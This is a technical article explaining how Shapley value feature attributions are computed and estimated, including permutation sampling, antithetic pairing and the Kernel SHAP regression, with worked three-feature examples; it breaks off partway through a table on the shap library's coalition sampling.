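# Estimation error in Shapley value explanations and the robustness of Kernel SHAP

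## What a Shapley value explanation computes and where errors enter

A Shapley value explanation divides a single prediction of a machine learning model among its input features. If a credit model scores an applicant well above the average, the explanation assigns a number to each feature (payment history, savings, loan size and so on), and the numbers add up to the difference between her score and the average score. The rule for dividing comes from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint venture among players who contributed unequally. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP. Their Kernel SHAP method, which computes the values with a weighted regression, is the best-known way to explain a model of any type.

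Exact Shapley values usually take too much computation to obtain, so most tools estimate them from a random sample. Two runs on the same prediction can therefore return different explanations. Whether such a difference is a mistake depends on what quantity the estimates are meant to approximate, which has to be defined carefully.

### From a model to a game

The calculation uses coalitions, which are subsets $S$ of the features. It treats the features in $S$ as present and the others as absent. A present feature keeps its value from the input being explained. Most models cannot run with missing values, so absent features usually take values from other rows of data, known as the background data.

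Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, illustrate this with a loan applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. Suppose we want to know what the model predicts from the payment history alone. The software keeps "good", pastes in the savings and loan size of some other applicant from the background data, and runs the model. It does the same with every other background row and averages the outputs. In symbols, with $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $B$ for the background rows and $\bar{S}$ for the absent features:

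$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(x_S,\, b_{\bar{S}})$$

The value function $v$ gives the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. So $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction over the background data, and $v(N)$, where $N$ is the full set of features, is the prediction itself.

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change it makes by joining, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This depends on who is already there. Savings may matter a great deal to a model that knows nothing else about an applicant and hardly at all to one that already has her payment history. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the orders in which the features could arrive. For $d$ features,

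$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in coalition $S$ come before feature $i$. There are $d!$ orders in total, and in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of them the members of $S$ come first, in any order, followed by $i$ and then the remaining features, also in any order.

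### A three-feature example

Take three features and the value function

$$v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2 + 12z_1z_2z_3$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Feature 1 is worth 10 by itself. Feature 2 adds 6, but only when feature 1 is there too, and feature 3 adds 12 only in the company of both. Three features make eight coalitions:

| Coalition | none | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | all |
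|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 28 |

With $d = 3$ the weights are 1/3 when the feature arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions of size one that it might join, and 1/3 when it arrives last. Feature 1 contributes 10 to the empty coalition, 16 to {2}, 10 to {3} and 28 to {2,3}, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(16) + \tfrac{1}{6}(10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(28) = 17$$

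Feature 2 contributes nothing to the empty coalition or to {3}, 6 to {1}, and 18 to {1,3}, because its arrival there also switches on the last term. Feature 3 contributes only when it comes last:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{6}(6) + \tfrac{1}{3}(18) = 7, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(12) = 4$$

The exact Shapley values are 17, 7 and 4, and they sum to 28.

### The axioms, and what they leave open

The usual justification for this average is a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies the four axioms listed in *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023). Efficiency requires the values to sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry requires two features that add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same value. Dummy requires a feature that adds nothing to any coalition to receive zero. Additivity requires that when one value function is the sum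 of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

These properties are enough to find the Shapley values in the example without computing any marginal contributions. By additivity, we can treat the example's three terms as separate games and add up the results. In the first, $10z_1$, features 2 and 3 are dummies, so feature 1 gets all 10. In $6z_1z_2$, feature 3 is a dummy and the other two are interchangeable, so they get 3 each. In the last term, all three are interchangeable, so each gets 4. The totals are 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 for feature 1, 3 + 4 = 7 for feature 2, and 4 for feature 3, the same values as before.

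Shapley needed only three axioms. *Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives his version of efficiency, which applies to any group of players that accounts for the whole value of the game. The dummy rule follows from this version. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from another set of axioms: local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or grow, the feature's value must not fall.

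The axioms assume a value function $v$, but a trained model does not come with one. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) collected the ways researchers had built $v$ from a model and found that they give very different attributions for the same prediction. They conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless here. That seems slightly too strong, since the theorem still determines the attributions once $v$ is chosen, though it doesn't determine which $v$ to choose. Readers can also mistake the axioms for guarantees about the model. The dummy axiom gives zero attribution to a feature that never changes $v$. Under some value functions, however, a feature the model doesn't use can change $v$ through its correlation with features the model does use, and so can receive a nonzero attribution.

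### Why exact values need every coalition

For $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and the exact formula uses all of them. Each $v(S)$ enters the Shapley value of every feature with a nonzero weight, which is positive if the feature belongs to $S$ and negative if it does not. Skipping a coalition therefore means guessing its value. If we guess 22 for the coalition {1,2} in the example, when its true value is 16, the results become 18, 8 and 2. Feature 3 then gets half its correct value, but the efficiency check still passes because the results sum to 28.

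Three features give only eight coalitions, but sixteen give 65,536 and thirty give about 1.07 billion. Each coalition value is an average over background rows, so the number of model runs is the number of coalitions times the number of rows. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 records from a credit-scoring dataset with 10 features, using all 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. This required about 920 million model predictions and took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. At the same speed, and with the same number of background rows, a single exact explanation of a 30-feature model would take nearly four months.

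Computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, a 1994 result that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits to Deng and Papadimitriou. So no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time for every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Particular kinds of model do allow shortcuts, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes two important ones. For a linear model with the value function given above, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value in the input and its average in the background data. For decision trees and tree ensembles, the Interventional TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background rows.

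For all other models, including neural networks, the practical approach is to evaluate only some of the coalitions and estimate the Shapley values from them. The number of coalitions evaluated for one explanation is called the budget.

### Four reasons why two explanations differ

The target of an explanation is the set of exact Shapley values for a stated model, input, value function and background data. Two analysts who explain the same prediction can get different numbers because they made errors in estimating the same target, because they had different targets, or both.

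The simplest source of error is the sampling of coalitions. Suppose two analysts each draw one random order of the three features in the example and record what each feature adds when it joins the coalition. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 10, 6 and 12 to features 1, 2 and 3. The order 3, 2, 1 gives 28 to feature 1 and nothing to the others. Both results miss the target of 17, 7 and 4. This is estimation error in the strict sense, and sampling more orders reduces it.

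Changing the background rows can change the exact Shapley values even when the model and input stay the same. The model $f(x) = 10x_1 + 6x_1x_2 + 12x_1x_2x_3$ reproduces the example's value function exactly when all three input features equal 1 and the background is a single row of zeros. If feature 2 in the background row is changed to 1, removing that feature has no effect, because its replacement has the same value as the original. The exact Shapley values then become 22, 0 and 6. They differ from the earlier values, but neither set contains any error.

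Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background distribution as part of the quantity being estimated. But swapping the background can also be an error. If the analysts had agreed to use both rows together as the background, the target would be the average of the two results, 19.5, 3.5 and 5 (Chen and colleagues point out that averaging over single rows always works for this value function). An analyst who used only the first row to save time and reported 17, 7 and 4 would then have made a sampling error. In practice, the intended background is often the whole training set, but the software uses perhaps a hundred rows of it, and the write-up doesn't say which defines the target.

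The third source is the rule for filling in absent features. The rule can use a single reference row, average over background rows while ignoring the present features (the marginal approach), or average only over values that are plausible given the present features (the conditional approach). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent, which real features seldom are. Changing the rule changes $v$ and therefore the Shapley values being estimated.

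Here too, whether something counts as an error depends on the target chosen beforehand. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional rule and introduced the marginal rule as an approximation. By that definition, a marginal explanation of a model with correlated features has an error that no amount of sampling can remove. Chen and colleagues treat marginal Shapley values as a legitimate target, and by their definition the same explanation does not have this error.

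The model itself can also vary, because training usually involves random choices. Retraining the same kind of model on the same data can give a different function with much the same predictions. Suppose retraining produced $g(x) = 16x_1 + 12x_1x_2x_3$. It also predicts 28 for the input above, but its exact Shapley values, with the row of zeros as background, are 20, 4 and 4. Hwang and colleagues observe that such a change in the values may reflect a real difference in how the models behave. An explainer that reported 17, 7 and 4 for both models would be wrong about $g$.

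So only the coalition sample is always a source of error, since a new model always means a new target. Whether a change in the background rows or the filling-in rule counts as error or as a new target depends on what the analyst stated. If the analyst stated nothing, the explanation has no definite target, and its error is undefined. In practice, these effects also occur together. A team that retrains its model, draws fresh background rows and reruns the explainer will see one overall change in the numbers, and cannot tell from that change how much each step contributed.

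### Accuracy, stability and robustness

Accuracy is how close an estimate is to its target. It's the property that matters most here and the hardest to check, because anyone who knew the target wouldn't need an estimate. To get a target for comparison, Chen and colleagues tested sampling methods on tree ensembles, where TreeSHAP computes the exact answer. Kelodjou and colleagues enumerated every coalition, which was so slow that they covered only 10 inputs on a dataset with 23 features. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) ran a sampling method for a long time, until the values settled, and used the result in place of the exact answer. These approaches are of little use to someone who has to explain a large neural network in limited time.

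Stability is the agreement between repeated explanations of the same input and the same model. Anyone can measure it by rerunning the explainer, which probably explains much of its popularity. An accurate method is also stable, because if every run is within some distance of the target, no two runs can be more than twice that distance apart. But stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since runs can agree perfectly with each other and still be far from the target.

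Kelodjou and colleagues group coalitions into layers, where layer $i$ contains every coalition with exactly $i$ features present or exactly $i$ features absent. One of their methods evaluates only the empty coalition, the full coalition and all the coalitions in layer 1. For each feature, it averages what the feature adds when it arrives first and what it adds when it arrives last. It then shifts all the values by the same amount so that they sum correctly. The method makes no random choices, so every run gives identical output.

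With three features, layer 1 contains all the remaining coalitions, and the method returns the exact values of 17, 7 and 4. If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores, the exact values become 17, 7, 4 and 0. The first-and-last averages are 19, 9, 6 and 0, which sum to 34 and exceed the prediction by 6, so the correction subtracts 1.5 from each, giving 17.5, 7.5, 4.5 and −1.5. The method has assigned a negative effect to an irrelevant feature, and rerunning it will always give the same result. Kelodjou and colleagues prove that these attributions satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity. They do not claim the dummy axiom, which would require the fourth feature's attribution to be 0.

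The error here is modest, and on real data it is often smaller. On the Boston housing data, Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 attributions with exact values for three types of model and found a mean $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. But for a support vector machine on a dataset of dry beans with 16 features, the mean was −0.07. A negative score means that the attributions did worse than giving every feature the same value. The median was 0.51, so some especially bad inputs lowered the mean. The ranking of features was also much more accurate than the sizes of their attributions. The method was equally stable on both datasets, so rerunning it would not have revealed that it was less accurate on the beans.

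Fixing the random seed of a sampling method similarly makes runs agree without reducing the error. If the code draws the order 1, 2, 3 every time, the example's explanation is always 10, 6 and 12.

An explanation method is robust if its explanations stay similar when the input or the model changes slightly. Kelodjou and colleagues take the idea from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who in 2018 measured robustness as the largest change in an explanation under small perturbations of the input. Kelodjou and colleagues call stability a necessary condition for robustness, because a method that gives different explanations for the same input can hardly be relied on to give similar ones for neighbouring inputs.

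Accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose the last term of the example model switches on only when feature 3 reaches 1. For an input with feature 3 at 1, the exact Shapley values are 17, 7 and 4. If feature 3 is lowered to 0.99, the exact values drop to 13, 3 and 0, because the prediction drops from 28 to 16. An estimator that smoothed over this jump would score better on robustness, but it would be less accurate and would hide an abrupt change in the model that a user may want to know about.

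## Estimating Shapley values by sampling feature orderings

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging marginal contributions over a random sample of the $d!$ possible feature orderings (permutations), instead of over all of them. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace the idea to 1960, when Irwin Mann and Shapley used random sampling to study the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, turned it into a general method for cooperative games. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) and presented it for regression models as well in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014).

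### The procedure

1. Draw an ordering of the features at random, with all $d!$ orderings equally likely.
2. Compute $v(\varnothing)$.
3. Add the features one at a time in the order drawn, compute $v$ after each addition, and record each feature's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat for $n$ orderings and average each feature's contributions.

If $P_i(\sigma)$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in the ordering $\sigma$, the estimate is

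$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[v(P_i(\sigma_k)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\sigma_k))\bigr]$$

One ordering takes $d+1$ evaluations of $v$ and gives a contribution for every feature, because the value after one feature joins is also the value before the next feature joins.

The example from the previous section, $v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2 + 12z_1z_2z_3$, has only six orderings:

| Ordering | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
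|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 17 | 7 | 4 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values, but no single ordering comes close to them. In the ordering 1, 3, 2, feature 2 gets the largest contribution, although feature 1's Shapley value is more than twice as large as feature 2's. None of the six orderings ranks all three features correctly. Every row still sums to 28, because the contributions are successive steps from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$. So estimates made this way always satisfy efficiency, even when they are inaccurate.

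### Why the estimate is unbiased and how fast its error falls

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the target. The sampling estimator is unbiased because all orderings are equally likely, so the expected contribution of feature $i$ in one random ordering is the plain average over all $d!$ orderings, which is $\phi_i$. Averaging $n$ such draws does not change the expectation. An unbiased estimator can still give an inaccurate result in a particular run, such as (10, 18, 0).

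How far a run is likely to miss depends on the variance of the contributions. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s contribution over single orderings, the average of $n$ independent draws has variance $\sigma_i^2/n$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\hat{\phi}_i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orderings. Feature 1's contributions differ from their mean of 17 by −7, −7, −1, 11, −7 and 11. The squares average 65, so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes $65/0.25 = 260$ orderings, and reaching 0.05 takes 26,000.

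With three features, sampling is unnecessary because evaluating eight coalitions gives the exact answer. But the number of features does not appear in the formula, so 260 orderings would also be enough for a model with 30 features whose contributions had the same variance. Those orderings would include at most 7,542 of about 1.07 billion coalitions.

The number of orderings needed for each feature grows in proportion to its variance, as Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) note in *SHAP@k*. Feature 3 has a variance of only 32, so after 260 orderings its standard error is about 0.35. That is nearly 9% of its value of 4, while feature 1's error of 0.5 is 3% of its value of 17. Small attributions can easily have the largest relative errors even when their absolute errors are the smallest.

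Analysts don't know the variance beforehand, but they can sometimes bound it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did so for classifiers that output probabilities. Their algorithm handles one feature at a time. For each sample, it draws both an ordering and a random set of replacement values for the absent features, so a sample takes only two runs of the model. The result of each sample must lie between −1 and 1, so the variance cannot exceed 1. In that worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of their exact values.

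The variances they measured were much lower, at most 0.44 for any feature across 23 datasets and eight kinds of classifier. On synthetic problems small enough to solve exactly, about a thousand samples per feature gave fairly low errors. Models that had learned little from their data needed the fewest samples. Because each feature is sampled separately, computation time grows with the number of features. On a dataset with 279 features, one explanation of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour on a laptop. Sampling features separately also removes the guarantee that the attributions sum correctly.

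### Pairing an ordering with its reverse

Feature 1 contributes least when it arrives first and most when it arrives last. If one ordering happens to put it early, it makes sense to follow with an ordering that puts it late, and the simplest choice is the same ordering reversed. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling. The example has three such pairs:

| Pair | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
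|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 13 | 9 | 6 |

All three pairs rank feature 1 first, and two of them rank all the features correctly. The averages are still 17, 7 and 4, so pairing introduces no bias. Feature 1's variance is now 8 per pair, compared with 32.5 for the average of two independent orderings. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes 32 pairs, or 64 orderings, instead of 260 independent orderings.

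The size of the gain depends on the correlation $\rho_i$ between feature $i$'s contribution in an ordering and its contribution in the reverse:

$$\text{Var}(\text{pair average}) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}(1+\rho_i)$$

The correlation is about −0.75 for feature 1, which cuts the variance to a quarter, and −0.5 for feature 3, which halves it. A positive correlation would make pairing worse than independent sampling. For example, suppose any one feature is worth 12, any two together are still worth 12, and all three are worth 24. A feature then adds 12 if it arrives first or last and nothing if it arrives in the middle. Reversing the ordering swaps the first and last features and leaves the middle one in place, so each feature adds the same amount in both orderings and the extra evaluations add no information.

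Models like this seem rare in practice. Mitchell and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features and compared five existing sampling methods against exact values from TreeSHAP. Reversed orderings had the lowest error on all six datasets.

### When one pair gives the exact answer

In some models, a single pair is enough. Suppose features interact at most two at a time, so that the value function has the form

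$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is what feature $i$ is worth alone, and $b_{ij}$ is what features $i$ and $j$ add by being present together. When feature $i$ joins after the features in $P$, it contributes $a_i + \sum_{j \in P} b_{ij}$. In the reversed ordering, the features that came after it now come before it, so it contributes $a_i$ plus its interactions with all the features outside $P$. Every other feature appears in exactly one of the two sums, and the average is

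$$a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}$$

The result does not depend on the ordering, so every pair gives the same number. The average over all pairs is the Shapley value, so that number must be the Shapley value. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) published a proof in *Shapley Values* after finding the claim stated without proof in the manual of Lundberg's SHAP software.

The condition fails in the example, and all the error in the table of pairs comes from the last term, $12z_1z_2z_3$. Without that term, $v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2$, and every pair gives the exact values of 13, 3 and 0. The term gives 12 to whichever feature arrives last. A pair therefore gives 6 to each of the two features at the ends of the ordering and nothing to the one in the middle, although each of the three should get 4.

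So if two pairs disagree, the value function must contain an interaction among at least three features. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no such interaction, because two of the three pairs in the example give feature 1 a value of 19, and both are off by 2.

Boosted trees with at most two splits on any path satisfy the condition if the explanation is of the raw score rather than a probability computed from it. Whether the condition holds also depends on how the software fills in absent features. Under the marginal rule, a model with only two-way interactions has a value function with only two-way interactions. The conditional rule can add higher-order interactions that the model does not have when features are correlated, because knowing one feature then changes the likely values of the others.

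### Additive recovery

Sampling can also get part of an explanation exactly right. Suppose the features fall into groups that do not interact with each other, so that the value function is a sum of separate games, one for each group. A feature's contribution then depends only on which members of its own group come before it in the ordering. Every single ordering, even without its reverse, therefore gives each group the correct total, for the same reason that all the contributions together sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Mayer and Wüthrich call this the additive recovery property and show that Kernel SHAP does not have it.

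They illustrate it with five features. Features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and features 3, 4 and 5 form a second group with a three-way interaction. One ordering and its reverse gave these results:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| One pair | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

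The first two values are exact because that group has only a two-way interaction. In the second group, the estimate for feature 4 is more than twice its true value, but the three estimates still sum to the correct total, 0.2719. If a credit model adds a score for repayment history to a score for income, and the software uses the marginal rule, one ordering is enough to divide the prediction correctly between the two scores. Sampling error then affects only how each score's share is divided among its features.

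In principle, an analyst can find such groups from the sampled contributions, because contributions from different groups are uncorrelated across orderings. Mayer and Wüthrich caution that estimated correlations are noisy and will not be exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide which ones to treat as zero.

### Choosing orderings more carefully

Stratified sampling estimates a feature's average contribution separately for each position in the ordering, then averages over the positions. In the example, feature 1 contributes 10 on average when it arrives first, 13 when second and 28 when last. Differences between these averages account for 62 of the contribution's total variance of 65, and stratifying removes that part. Few games benefit this much. Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, reported gains of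 around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. The method needs samples for every feature at every position, at least $2d^2$ in the version that Mitchell and colleagues tested. They left it out for their datasets with 90 and 107 features because it required too much computation.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the whole sample of orderings as evenly as possible. Mitchell and colleagues tried several, including kernel herding, which measures how similar two orderings are by counting the pairs of features that they place in opposite order. At each step, it adds the candidate least similar to the orderings already in the sample. Under certain conditions, its error falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their orthogonal method treats orderings as points on a sphere, with each ordering opposite its reverse. It draws a set of perpendicular directions, adds their opposites, and takes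 the nearest ordering to each. This produces groups of $2(d-1)$ related orderings, whereas pairing produces groups of 2. A third method places points on the same sphere using a Sobol sequence, a standard way to fill a space evenly.

On the boosted trees, the orthogonal method did about as well as reversed pairs for small samples and better on all six datasets as the samples grew. Kernel herding did well with 8 and 10 features but worse than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. The Sobol method did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six datasets, but it had the lowest estimated error on all eight photographs in a test with an image classifier. Exact values could not feasibly be computed for the photographs, so Mitchell and colleagues compared each method with its own average over 25 runs, which tests stability.

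Spreading orderings evenly also gets harder as features are added. With 1,000 orderings of 10 features, a standard measure of unevenness was 0.013 for kernel herding and 0.027 for reversed pairs. With 200 features, it was 0.026 for kernel herding and 0.027 for reversed pairs, and kernel herding took about four minutes to choose the orderings, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for reversed pairs.

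## How Kernel SHAP turns sampled coalitions into a regression

Permutation sampling works with marginal contributions, so it evaluates coalitions in chains where each coalition has one more feature than the last. Kernel SHAP can use any combination of coalitions. It treats each coalition as a data point, with the presence or absence of the features as inputs and $v(S)$ as the output, and fits a linear function to the points. The function's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

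### The weighted regression

The linear function assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$ to every coalition it joins:

$$u(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

Few models behave this way, so $u$ usually cannot match $v$ everywhere. The regression chooses the coefficients that bring it as close as possible, by minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\,\bigl[u(S) - v(S)\bigr]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

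The weights are known as the Shapley kernel:

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions because the kernel would divide by zero there and give them infinite weight. Lundberg and Lee interpret the infinite weights as constraints that $u$ must equal $v$ exactly for those two coalitions. Software can enforce these constraints by fixing the intercept at $v(\varnothing)$ and replacing one coefficient with the required total minus all the other coefficients. This leaves an ordinary weighted regression with $d-1$ unknowns.

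If the regression includes all $2^d - 2$ other coalitions (the proper coalitions), its solution is exactly the Shapley values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, credit this characterization to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee started from LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. LIME's weights were a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would return Shapley values. Their theorem also requires a regression without regularization, meaning no penalty on the size or number of coefficients, but the most widely used software applies regularization by default.

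### Why these weights work

The constraint already fixes the sum of the attributions, so the regression only has to get the differences between them right. Take two features, $i$ and $j$. Only coalitions that contain exactly one of them can tell them apart. For any weights that depend only on coalition size, setting the derivatives of the regression problem to zero gives

$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \frac{\sum_{S} \mu(S)\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S_{i \to j})\bigr]}{\sum_{S} \mu(S)}$$

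where both sums run over the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$, and $S_{i \to j}$ is the same coalition with $j$ in place of $i$. So the difference between two coefficients is a weighted average of what the coalition loses when $j$ replaces $i$.

The difference between two Shapley values is also an average of these replacement effects, and in that average every coalition size from 1 to $d-1$ has the same total weight. The Shapley kernel is the choice of $\mu$ that produces these equal totals. Other choices would still give attributions with the correct sum, but they would weight some coalition sizes more than others and in general would not return the Shapley values.

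In the running example, $v = 10z_1 + 6z_1z_2 + 12z_1z_2z_3$, replacing feature 1 with feature 2 lowers $v$ by 10, both when {1} becomes {2} and when {1,3} becomes {2,3}. The Shapley values of features 1 and 2, which are 17 and 7, therefore also differ by 10.

### The example with every coalition

With three features, the kernel gives all six coalitions of one or two features the same weight, 1/3. Coalition {1} has a value of 10, so its squared error is $(\beta_1 - 10)^2$. Coalition {2,3} has a value of 0, and because the coefficients are constrained to sum to 28, its fitted value is $28 - \beta_1$ and its squared error is $(\beta_1 - 28)^2$. Together, the two coalitions pull $\beta_1$ towards 19, the midpoint of 10 and 28. In the same way, {2} and {1,3} pull $\beta_2$ towards 9, and {3} and {1,2} pull $\beta_3$ towards 6.

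These three numbers sum to 34, which is 6 too high. The regression removes the excess with the smallest possible increase in squared error by subtracting 2 from each, which gives the exact Shapley values of 17, 7 and 4.

The fit itself is poor:

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Fitted value | 17 | 7 | 4 | 24 | 21 | 11 |

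The fitted values are too high for every coalition, by between 4 and 11. The model outputs 12 only when all three features are present, and no linear function can reproduce that. The residuals, the gaps between fitted and actual values, therefore measure how strongly the features interact, not the error in the attributions, which is zero here.

### The example with only some coalitions

Suppose the budget allows only the coalitions {1} and {1,2}. The first gives $\beta_1 = 10$, the second gives $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 16$, and the constraint assigns the rest to feature 3. The result is (10, 6, 12), with residuals of zero. An analyst who judged explanations by their fit would prefer this one to the exact answer, even though it gives feature 3 three times its correct value.

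These are also the contributions from the ordering 1, 2, 3, because the proper coalitions along any one ordering supply $d-1$ equations and the constraint supplies one more, which is just enough to determine the $d$ coefficients. The regression will perfectly fit any sample with no more information than that, just as a straight line always fits two points.

A sample can also contain too little information for the regression to have a unique solution. If the only sampled coalitions are {1} and {2,3}, feature 1 gets 19 and features 2 and 3 together get 9. Because features 2 and 3 are either both present or both absent in each coalition, the data don't determine how to split the 9 between them.

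If the sample instead contains the four coalitions {1}, {2,3}, {1,2} and {3}, the first two still pull $\beta_1$ towards 19, and the last two pull $\beta_3$ towards 6. Neither {2} nor {1,3} is in the sample, so feature 2 receives what is left of the 28. The result is (19, 3, 6), which ranks features 2 and 3 in the wrong order even though the sample covers two-thirds of the proper coalitions and the attributions sum correctly.

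### The closed-form estimator

Covert and Lee write the solution for any sample as a formula. Write each sampled coalition as a column $z_k$ of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature present. If the software draws $n$ coalitions with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, the sampling already accounts for the weights and every draw counts equally in the regression. The estimator uses two averages over the sample:

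$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k z_k^{\top}, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k\,\bigl[v(z_k) - v(\mathbf{0})\bigr]$$

The matrix $\hat{A}$ records how often features appear together. Its diagonal holds the share of coalitions that contain each feature, and its other entries hold the share that contain each pair. The vector $\hat{b}$ adds up the values of the coalitions that contain each feature and divides by $n$. The estimate is

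$$\hat{\beta} = \hat{A}^{-1}\left(\hat{b} - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\hat{A}^{-1}\hat{b} - v(\mathbf{1}) + v(\mathbf{0})}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\hat{A}^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ and $\mathbf{0}$ are columns of ones and zeros, so that $v(\mathbf{1})$ is the value of the full coalition and $v(\mathbf{0})$ that of the empty one. The first part, $\hat{A}^{-1}\hat{b}$, is the regression without the constraint, and the fraction corrects the sum.

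With all six coalitions of the example, each feature appears in half of them and each pair in a sixth, and $\hat{b}$ is (6, 2.67, 1.67) after rounding. The regression without the constraint gives (11.8, 1.8, −1.2). These coefficients sum to 12.4, which is 15.6 short of the required 28, so the correction adds 5.2 to each and gives (17, 7, 4). The correction is equal across features here because every feature appears equally often, and so does every pair. Random samples usually lack this balance, so the correction differs between features.

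The formula needs $\hat{A}$ to have an inverse. The sample of {1} and {1,2} gives an $\hat{A}$ without one, because feature 3 never appears in the sample, although replacing one coefficient as described above still solves the regression. Covert and Lee could not prove that the estimator is unbiased, because the formula multiplies $\hat{b}$ by the inverse of $\hat{A}$ and both vary from one random sample to the next.

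### Which coalitions the library evaluates

The formula assumes purely random draws, but the shap library, the Python package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's paper, improves on this by evaluating all of the smallest and largest coalitions and drawing at random only from the rest. It does this because the Shapley kernel gives these coalitions the most weight and there are few of them. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

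Kelodjou and colleagues describe how it decides. Starting from layer 1, it enumerates a layer if the remaining budget covers all the layer's coalitions and if the layer has enough weight to justify the expense. At the first layer that fails either test, it switches to random sampling from all the layers that remain. Their example has 15 features and a budget of 1,200. The library enumerates the 30 coalitions in layer 1 and the 210 in layer 2, then samples the other 960 from layers 3 to 7. The kernel implies roughly the following split:

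| Layer | Coalitions | Share of total weight | Evaluated |
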